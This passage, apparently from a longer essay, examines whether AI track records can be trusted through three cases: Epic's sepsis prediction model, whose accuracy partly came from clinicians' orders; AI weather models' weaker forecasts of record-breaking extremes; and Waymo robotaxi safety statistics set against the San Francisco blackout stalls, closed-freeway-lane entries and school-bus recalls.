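Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores given after that point. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time. The strictest cut-off was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test.

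| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so even the 0.62 includes many scores that came too late to give clinicians new information.

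Early prediction is harder for any model because the patient's record contains less data. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 at the second cut-off to 0.51 at the third, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The earlier timing could therefore explain much of the drop for Epic's model, and that model's reliance on clinicians' orders probably added to it.

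All three AUCs are accurate. The 0.87 measures how well the scores from a whole stay separate patients who had sepsis from those who didn't. A nurse needs to know which patients have sepsis that nobody has noticed, and the 0.47 comes much closer to measuring how well the model identifies them. The model had learned to use a judgement that someone had already made, as with the surgical ink in the photographs of skin lesions. A larger study of the same kind would only have made the 0.87 more precise.

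A model that ranks patients poorly may still do some good if its alerts prompt staff to act on suspicions they already have. Healthcare Innovation reported Epic's claim that a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina had linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, and Epic (2021) publicized an independent study in which patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no change in how quickly patients got antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after comparison that found 44% lower odds of death, but warn that closer attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count, which alone would lower the death rate.

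### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the original fixed formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. It also replaces the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. A spokesperson said in a report carried by the AI Incident Database that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

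In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new one, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

The new version passed the kind of test that the original had failed at Michigan. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. When they counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the new model's AUC fell by just one to three points. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

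Most of its alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. The results leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a routine blood count was available, because Epic considers scores unreliable at that stage. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

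The overall AUC can hide large differences between groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and found an AUC of 0.89. More than two-thirds of those encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home. Only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below a very sick patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. The AUC again depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores had an AUC of 0.94 under criteria based on Medicare's and 0.85 under the CDC's.

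Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before treatment. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores up to the first lactate order.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) question the usual way of scoring such models in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted one score per stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. Choosing scores this way requires knowing when sepsis will begin, and it discards any earlier false alarms for septic patients.

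When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals temporarily mute a patient's alerts after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts caused later correct ones to be muted. The lack of local tuning may partly explain these low AUCs. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but used tuned copies of the system, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours.

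### What a local test can detect

Epic and its critics now agree that hospitals should check such models on their own patients. Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that this matched its guidance to customers, and that the pooled results of Patel and colleagues came largely from first-generation models. But Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them, and they present local testing as a recommendation, not an existing rule. In 2021, Singh called for more regulatory oversight.

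Mass General Brigham and Tufts both ran the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so the scores could not influence treatment. Such a test can measure how well the model ranks local patients, how many alerts each threshold would produce and how far ahead of clinicians the alerts would come. It can also find groups of patients for whom the model works badly, if those groups contain enough cases. The Mass General Brigham test included 1,397 maternity admissions, but only one patient had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and only one under the CDC's definition. With so few cases, the AUCs of 0.80 and 0.04, respectively, are no use as estimates.

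A local test also has the weaknesses of the sepsis definition it uses. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If nobody treats a patient's sepsis, the test records the patient as not having it and counts a correct alert as a false alarm. The test therefore can't measure how often the model finds cases that clinicians miss altogether, which is where an alert could help most.

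The warnings may also come later than clinicians would start treatment, even when they precede the defined onset of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At the best-balanced threshold in the Mass General Brigham test, the median warning came only 3.4 hours before onset. The evidence is thin, because the clinicians judged only eight cases and did so on paper.

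Good results in a silent test do not show that patients will benefit, as Dutta and colleagues point out. Patient benefit also depends on what staff do with the alerts, including whether they ignore them or rely on them too much. Measuring that benefit requires comparing patients treated with and without the alerts.

Live alerts can also distort the model's later record. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after their four health systems switched models. But all four had already been using alerts from the old version, and the researchers expect the risk to be greater where a hospital introduces an entirely new system.

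## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, with much less dispute about the right answer than in diagnosing sepsis. Weather models therefore build up very large track records, and on many measures AI models now have the better ones. Researchers disagree about how far this advantage extends to weather more extreme than anything in the models' training data.

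### Physics-based models and AI models

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, laid out on a grid. A supercomputer then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how that state will change, one time step after another. A leading example is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

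An AI model starts from a similar estimate but replaces those equations with a neural network trained on past weather to predict conditions six or twelve hours ahead. Each prediction is fed back in as the next starting point, which extends the forecast to many days. The training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, and start in 1979. ERA5 combines past observations with a physics-based model, so part of AI models' skill comes from the older method.

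Either kind of model can be deterministic, producing one forecast, or probabilistic, producing an "ensemble" of many forecasts whose spread reflects the uncertainty.

### The record on hurricanes

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarizes a paper that the company's researchers and outside forecasters published in *Nature* in August. They trained an AI model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on observations of almost 5,000 historical storms. For cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this to about a decade of progress in forecasting.

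DeepMind's model has also done well in live use. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it beat the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season. It did so again in 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), up to 6 September it had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and its five-day errors were as much as 30% below the NHC's. In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the hurricane came ashore there,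 near Destin.

The 2026 results are less dramatic for storm strength than for track. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the NHC's official forecast, and the best performer was HCCA, a blend of several models that continually corrects for their biases. A model that forecasts tracks well can still forecast strength poorly. In 2025, ECMWF's own AI model forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its strength forecasts were worse than assuming typical behaviour for the place and season.

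For a physical reason, a model's good record on storm tracks is little evidence that it can forecast storm strength. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that a storm's path depends mostly on winds across a large region, and that those winds are not rare. Even an extraordinary hurricane can be carried along by fairly ordinary winds. Decades of weather are therefore relevant experience for forecasting its path, but only other very strong storms may be relevant for forecasting its strength.

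### The test on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for weather outside the range of the training data. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and counted any later value beyond these extremes as a record. They tested 2018 and 2020 because forecasts from the AI models were available for those years. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

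These numbers overstate the amount of independent evidence, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. A record in this sense is also not necessarily dangerous, since it may be a mild January temperature that exceeds every earlier January reading in that cell.

The team compared HRES with three deterministic AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a group in Shanghai. They also tested the "operational" versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the data available to a working forecaster, making five AI models in all. They measured error as the root mean square error, or RMSE:

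RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

Across all 2020 weather, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three main AI models had lower wind errors at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

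The overall figures could not have shown this, because heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the land values in 2020. If a model's RMSE were 1.5 degrees on ordinary weather and 4 degrees on heat records, its overall RMSE would be 1.504 degrees.

The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. A model that could never forecast beyond the old record would show this pattern, because its error would always be at least as large as the margin. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as behaving as if they had a soft cap of this kind. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

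The AI models also forecast too few records. For any given share of records caught, HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast. The AI models tended to miss the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, so agreement among them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Testing models only on days when a record was broken can make a bad model look good. A model that forecast a record every day would do well on those days, and its false alarms on other days wouldn't be counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid it, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still performed better.

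The comparison could also have been unfair because, in the main test, the team scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. This is standard practice, but the two references differ slightly. When the team scored HRES and the operational AI models against the same analysis, HRES again did better on record-breaking weather.

### Why AI models might fall short

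The explanation that Zhang and colleagues propose has several steps.

1. Developers often train deterministic models to minimize squared error. The single forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 42 degrees and a 90% chance of 34, the best forecast by this measure is 34.8.
2. Averaging smooths out peaks. If the hot air does arrive, the forecast of 34.8 will be more than seven degrees too low, even though the model followed its training objective perfectly.
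3. Extremes are rare in the training data, so getting them wrong costs a model little during training.
4. Beyond the old extremes there are no examples at all, which is the problem of unseen types from the first section.
5. The equations in a physics-based model apply in the same way on either side of a record.

The first two steps of the explanation follow from the mathematics of squared error, and the test established the pattern of errors. The claim that those steps explain the pattern is conjecture. Zhang and colleagues write that the difference in method "likely explains" the results. They did not retrain any model, so they could not separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of missing examples.

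Two details of their test suggest that neither is the whole story. Smoothing should matter least at short range, when there is little uncertainty to average over, yet that is where the AI models trailed HRES the most. And the operational GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes both test years. It still did worse than HRES on the records of 2020, although examples of those very events were in its data. (A round of extra training may do little to change what a model learned from the previous four decades.)

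### Removing the strong storms

Sun and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They trained it from scratch on different versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. As a control, they made another version of the same size by deleting a random quarter of the data that contained no such storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

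The networks trained on the full data and those trained with random deletions forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Those trained without strong storms failed, and their output showed no sign of a problem. Their forecast pressures barely went below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, they predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of their forecasts had the storm weakening at first and then recovering slowly to about Category 3.

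These networks scored about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of strong cyclones. Someone choosing by the usual scores would have had no reason to prefer the networks that could forecast a Category 5 storm.

The result was different when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms could still forecast some of them, evidently by drawing on strong storms in other oceans. They did much better than the networks trained without any strong tropical storms, and for 3 of 13 western Pacific storms they matched the networks trained on the full data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms had the same partial success. Sun and colleagues have since pointed to similar behaviour in other AI models when they forecast extreme rainfall.

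The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many equally low pressures, in the winter storms of the middle latitudes. These did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by rising moist air, and their winds are strongest near the centre, whereas winter storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and their winds are much less closely tied to pressure.

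A storm is "new" to a model if the model's training data contained no storms that work in a similar way, anywhere in the world. A local record is a poor guide to this. Most people in Dubai had never experienced anything like the rainfall of 2024, but GraphCast predicted it well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have resembled past extremes in other regions. Their own test counts every local record as new, so it groups weather that had no precedent anywhere together with weather that was unusual only for its location.

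The experiment used only one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to behave the same way because they learn the same way, but they call this speculation.

### Newer models

The most obvious objection to Zhang and colleagues is that they tested outdated AI models. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, called the models an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Newer AI models are probabilistic. Zhang and colleagues had not tested these, but expected them to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same data.

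Two papers from October 2026 tested probabilistic AI models on record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that they outperform leading physics-based models for most of the variables and ranges it examined, even beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds the same for heat, with models that include DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2. These results go against the expectation that AI models would do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking weather.

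Using many forecasts instead of one probably matters here. In the example above, a deterministic model that forecasts 34.8 degrees doesn't show that 42 is possible. An ensemble can have the same average while a tenth of its members reach 42, and a forecaster can act on a 10% chance. *Beyond the record* argues that testing ensembles is fairer than testing single forecasts.

These results show that AI models don't always fail beyond the historical record. They don't contradict Sun and colleagues, because a local record can resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, whereas the networks in that experiment were trained without strong tropical storms from any ocean. In the heat paper, GenCast's results were very similar to those of EMOS, a standard statistical method for correcting ensemble forecasts. Some of AI's advantage over physics-based forecasts may therefore come from biases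 in those forecasts that a simple correction can remove.

Newer AI models predict cyclones' positions well but, like older ones, make their peak winds too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 storms. For the 2025 season, they tested FGN, the network design behind WeatherNext 2. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. Its advantage was larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were good only at ordinary weather. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's were within 10% of the reference.

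FGN may underestimate the strongest cyclone winds because ERA5 itself underestimates them, rather than because examples are missing. The strengths FGN predicted stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. If ERA5 is the cause, the model accurately learned the patterns in a faulty record, much as a sepsis model does when it learns from hospital bills. DeepMind's hurricane model also trained on storm observations, which may be why it predicts strength better. In 2025 it helped the NHC warn of Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening before the storm hit Jamaica.

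A single heatwave can't settle how AI models compare with HRES on record-breaking weather, because results vary with the event, the model and whether the forecast is for the highest or lowest temperature. AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, according to a review of earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) tested three current AI models on the same heatwave. Only one, ECMWF's AIFS, beat HRES at every range on the event's highest temperature, and none beat it on the lowest. All three did better than HRES on marginal temperature events.

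### Choosing between two models

Suppose a forecaster has one model that is better on most days and another that is better on record-breaking days. Nobody knows beforehand which days will break records, so the forecaster has to choose a model based on the chance of a record, given the information available.

Let p be that chance. Let a be the value of the AI model's advantage on an ordinary day, and b the value of the physics-based model's advantage on a record day. If the forecaster must pick one, the AI model is the better choice when

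(1 − p) × a > p × b, which means p < a / (a + b)

If an accurate forecast is worth fifty times as much on a record day, and the two advantages are otherwise equal, the threshold for switching from the AI model is a 1/51 chance of a record, or about 2%. The average rate of heat records in 2020 was only 0.09%, so the forecaster should use the AI model by default and switch when there are signs that the chance of a record has risen above 2%.

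The signs that prompt a switch to the physics-based model must not come only from a deterministic AI model, because one that rarely forecasts records will rarely trigger a switch. The physics-based model has to keep running even on the many days when nobody uses its forecast, and Zhang and colleagues recommend funding both kinds of model for this reason. A sensible trigger would be a forecast near the old record from the physics-based model, or from a probabilistic model that has proved reliable on records.

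Current observations can also show that a case is outside the model's training data. In the experiment that left storms out of the training data, some forecasts began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm the data contained. A forecaster who knew what was in the data could have seen this before reading the forecast. This check would not have helped with forecasts that began while the storm was still weak, because the starting conditions resembled those in the training data.

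Forecasters seldom have to pick one model. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its blends for track and strength that year, and that its specialists decide which models best capture a given storm. But if three AI models miss a heat record that one physics-based model predicts, an equal average will be closer to the AI forecasts, so the weights should depend on the type of weather. A correction based on past errors, like HCCA's, also needs past cases that resemble the present one.

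Forecasters can also divide the work by the quantity being forecast. Given the results up to September 2026, it made sense to rely on DeepMind's model for a hurricane's track and on HCCA for its strength. This is easier than dividing the work by type of day, because forecasters always know which quantity they are forecasting.

Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than any other forecast, including the NHC's. But its predicted track jumped around between runs, while the NHC moved its forecast gradually east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the season's figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials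 deciding whether to evacuate an island can't reverse the decision every six hours.

Any such division of labour needs checking again whenever a model changes. In August 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) described a fix for AI models' tendency to forecast cyclones as too weak. Local 10 reports that, in tests on the 2025 season, the fix cut the intensity error of ECMWF's AI model by a factor of three. But it applied only to the single-run version, and the ensembles that hurricane forecasters mostly use still forecast cyclones as too weak.

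## Waymo's robotaxis in blackouts and on freeways

A forecaster who distrusts one weather model can check another, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has no alternative to switch to, so the company and its regulators have to decide beforehand which roads and conditions the car may handle. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, publishes detailed safety data relevant to those decisions, and its record is very good. Since the autumn of 2025, however, its cars have stalled across San Francisco, driven into closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses. Hardly any of this affects the published figures, because they count crashes.

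### How Waymo measures its safety

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in those areas, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. That is 55 fewer, which implies three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Luck can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of three reaches up to about 8.8, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

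The comparison uses Waymo data from crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires from every operator of driverless cars. Data on human drivers come from police records and mileage figures for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a lot by city. Its rate of crashes with any injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 65% below the human rate in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco, and the overall reduction of 82% depends partly on where the cars drove. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 cities, ten more than the record covers.

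Waymo's safety record also varies by type of crash. In collisions with other vehicles at intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. In front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, they had 88 against an expected 169. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the figures don't show how often its car was the one hit.

One objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober drivers alone. Its answer on old cars is better, because car age explains little of the difference in injury claims. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

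Other limits are harder to remove. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. By the rule of three from the first section, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the death rate for all US driving. Waymo's researchers also designed the comparison themselves, though they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on the page, praises this openness but does not comment on the results.

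The most important limit for what followed is that the human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo stated this restriction in an earlier version of the page, which covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025. The later version keeps it, and Waymo says there that its freeway mileage is still too small for a comparison. The 95% is therefore not evidence about whether its cars are safer than people on freeways.

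Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the hard situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This argument is fair for common situations where a driver's mistake leads to a crash, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is much weaker for rare situations and for serious mistakes that usually don't cause a collision. For example, a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to the crash-free mileage. Rivers (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, contrasting the 95% figure with things that most people do reliably, like stopping when a police officer tells them to.

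### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars could cross dark signals, and by the company's count they crossed about 7,000 that day. But a car would sometimes send staff a request for confirmation before it went ahead. During the blackout, so many of these requests arrived at once that staff could not keep up, and cars waited where they were.

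More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) account of a March 2026 hearing. Waymo eventually suspended the service. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go out and retrieve the car manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The same surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

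Waymo calls its human helpers "Remote Assistance" and gives them part of the credit for its safe growth. It therefore earned its good record with cars backed by staff who had time to answer. During the blackout, the staff no longer had that time, although the software had not changed. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars it runs per remote operator, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests would overwhelm the operators again.

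An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,500 cars each need help once every five hours, and each request takes a minute to handle. That makes 300 requests an hour, enough to keep five people busy. A staff of 15 can handle 900 an hour and will almost never fall behind, because the cars run into trouble independently and their requests are spread out. Then a blackout causes every car to need help once every ten minutes. The staff receives 9,000 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 8,100 an hour. With twice the staff, it would still grow by 7,200 an hour.

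### Why a per-mile rate hides failures with a common cause

Suppose there are two fleets of 1,500 cars. In the first, each car stalls on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. In the second, all the cars stall together on one day in 1,000. Both fleets average 1.5 stalls a day, and if they drive the same distance, they have the same number of stalls per million miles. But the first fleet needs only a tow truck or two on a typical day, while the second can run for years without trouble and then block streets across the city in a single afternoon.

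After 500 days, the first fleet will have had about 750 stalls, enough to estimate its stall rate accurately. The second has a 61% chance of having had none (0.999^500), in which case its operator could truthfully report a perfect record over many millions of miles. Salako and Zhao's model has the same consequence, though its failures come in runs over time rather than across many cars at once.

The number of trials in a track record depends on the question. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a single car can get across a dark intersection, but they count as only one trial of whether the fleet can cope with a citywide blackout. The fleet failed that trial, and driving more miles on ordinary days would not add another.

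Human drivers can also fail for a shared reason, since a dark signal affects everyone who reaches it. But they differ in caution and skill, and they don't wait for the same small group of people to answer before moving. Waymo told the hearing that it had since adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. These changes sound sensible, but we won't know whether they are enough until the next surge or a drill that imitates one.

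### Closed freeway lanes

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo drove on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025. The first reported trouble with closed lanes came within half a year of that launch.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a formal defect notice and a software update. This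 update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority over other freeway hazards and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Citing documents for a second freeway recall, Rivers reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets as well.

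On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that number comes from the federal filing for the June recall, so someone has probably confused the two. Waymo had no software remedy yet for the closed lanes, and kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

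Waymo stressed that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall, which is about police officers directing traffic by hand, did follow a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished installing an update for that problem on 6 November.

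The reply about closed lanes is weaker than it sounds, because eleven entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 24% per entry (1 − 0.05^(1/11)). That limit also assumes the eleven entries were independent, which they may not have been. Of the 24 events in spring and autumn, 15 happened on three days, as one might expect of cars that all run the same software.

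The limits for rare situations would be loose even if the cars had handled them without a single failure in all 271 million miles:

| How often the situation arises | Times in the record | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | about 27,000 | 0.01% |
| Once in 1 million miles | about 270 | 1.1% |
| Once in 10 million miles | about 27 | 10.5% |
| Once in 100 million miles | about 3 | 63% |

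A car that would fail six times out of ten in the last kind of situation could still have a clean record. Closed freeway lanes are much more common than that, but they were rare in Waymo's record because its cars had spent so little time on freeways with paying passengers. That changed quickly once the freeway service opened.

### School buses after the software fix

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Some of Waymo's cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault had two parts. The cars had long had a feature that made them get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how they predict what other road users are about to do. After this change, the software could classify a car waiting behind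 a bus as holding the bus up, and the car would drive on.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

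Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that a Waymo spokesperson said at the time that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district had recorded another violation after hearing that the problem was solved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating violations including one from 12 January 2026.

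On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

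This shows that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents happened in the eight weeks between the first known case and the completed fix, and 60 in the 50 weeks between the fix and the query. Most would then have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had dropped from 5 to 1.2. A growing fleet would make the improvement per mile larger, while school holidays would make the improvement per school day smaller. Outsiders can't do the real calculation because NHTSA withheld the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. A citation requires somebody to notice and report the car, so the number of citations is only a lower limit on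 violations.

### What an update does to the earlier record

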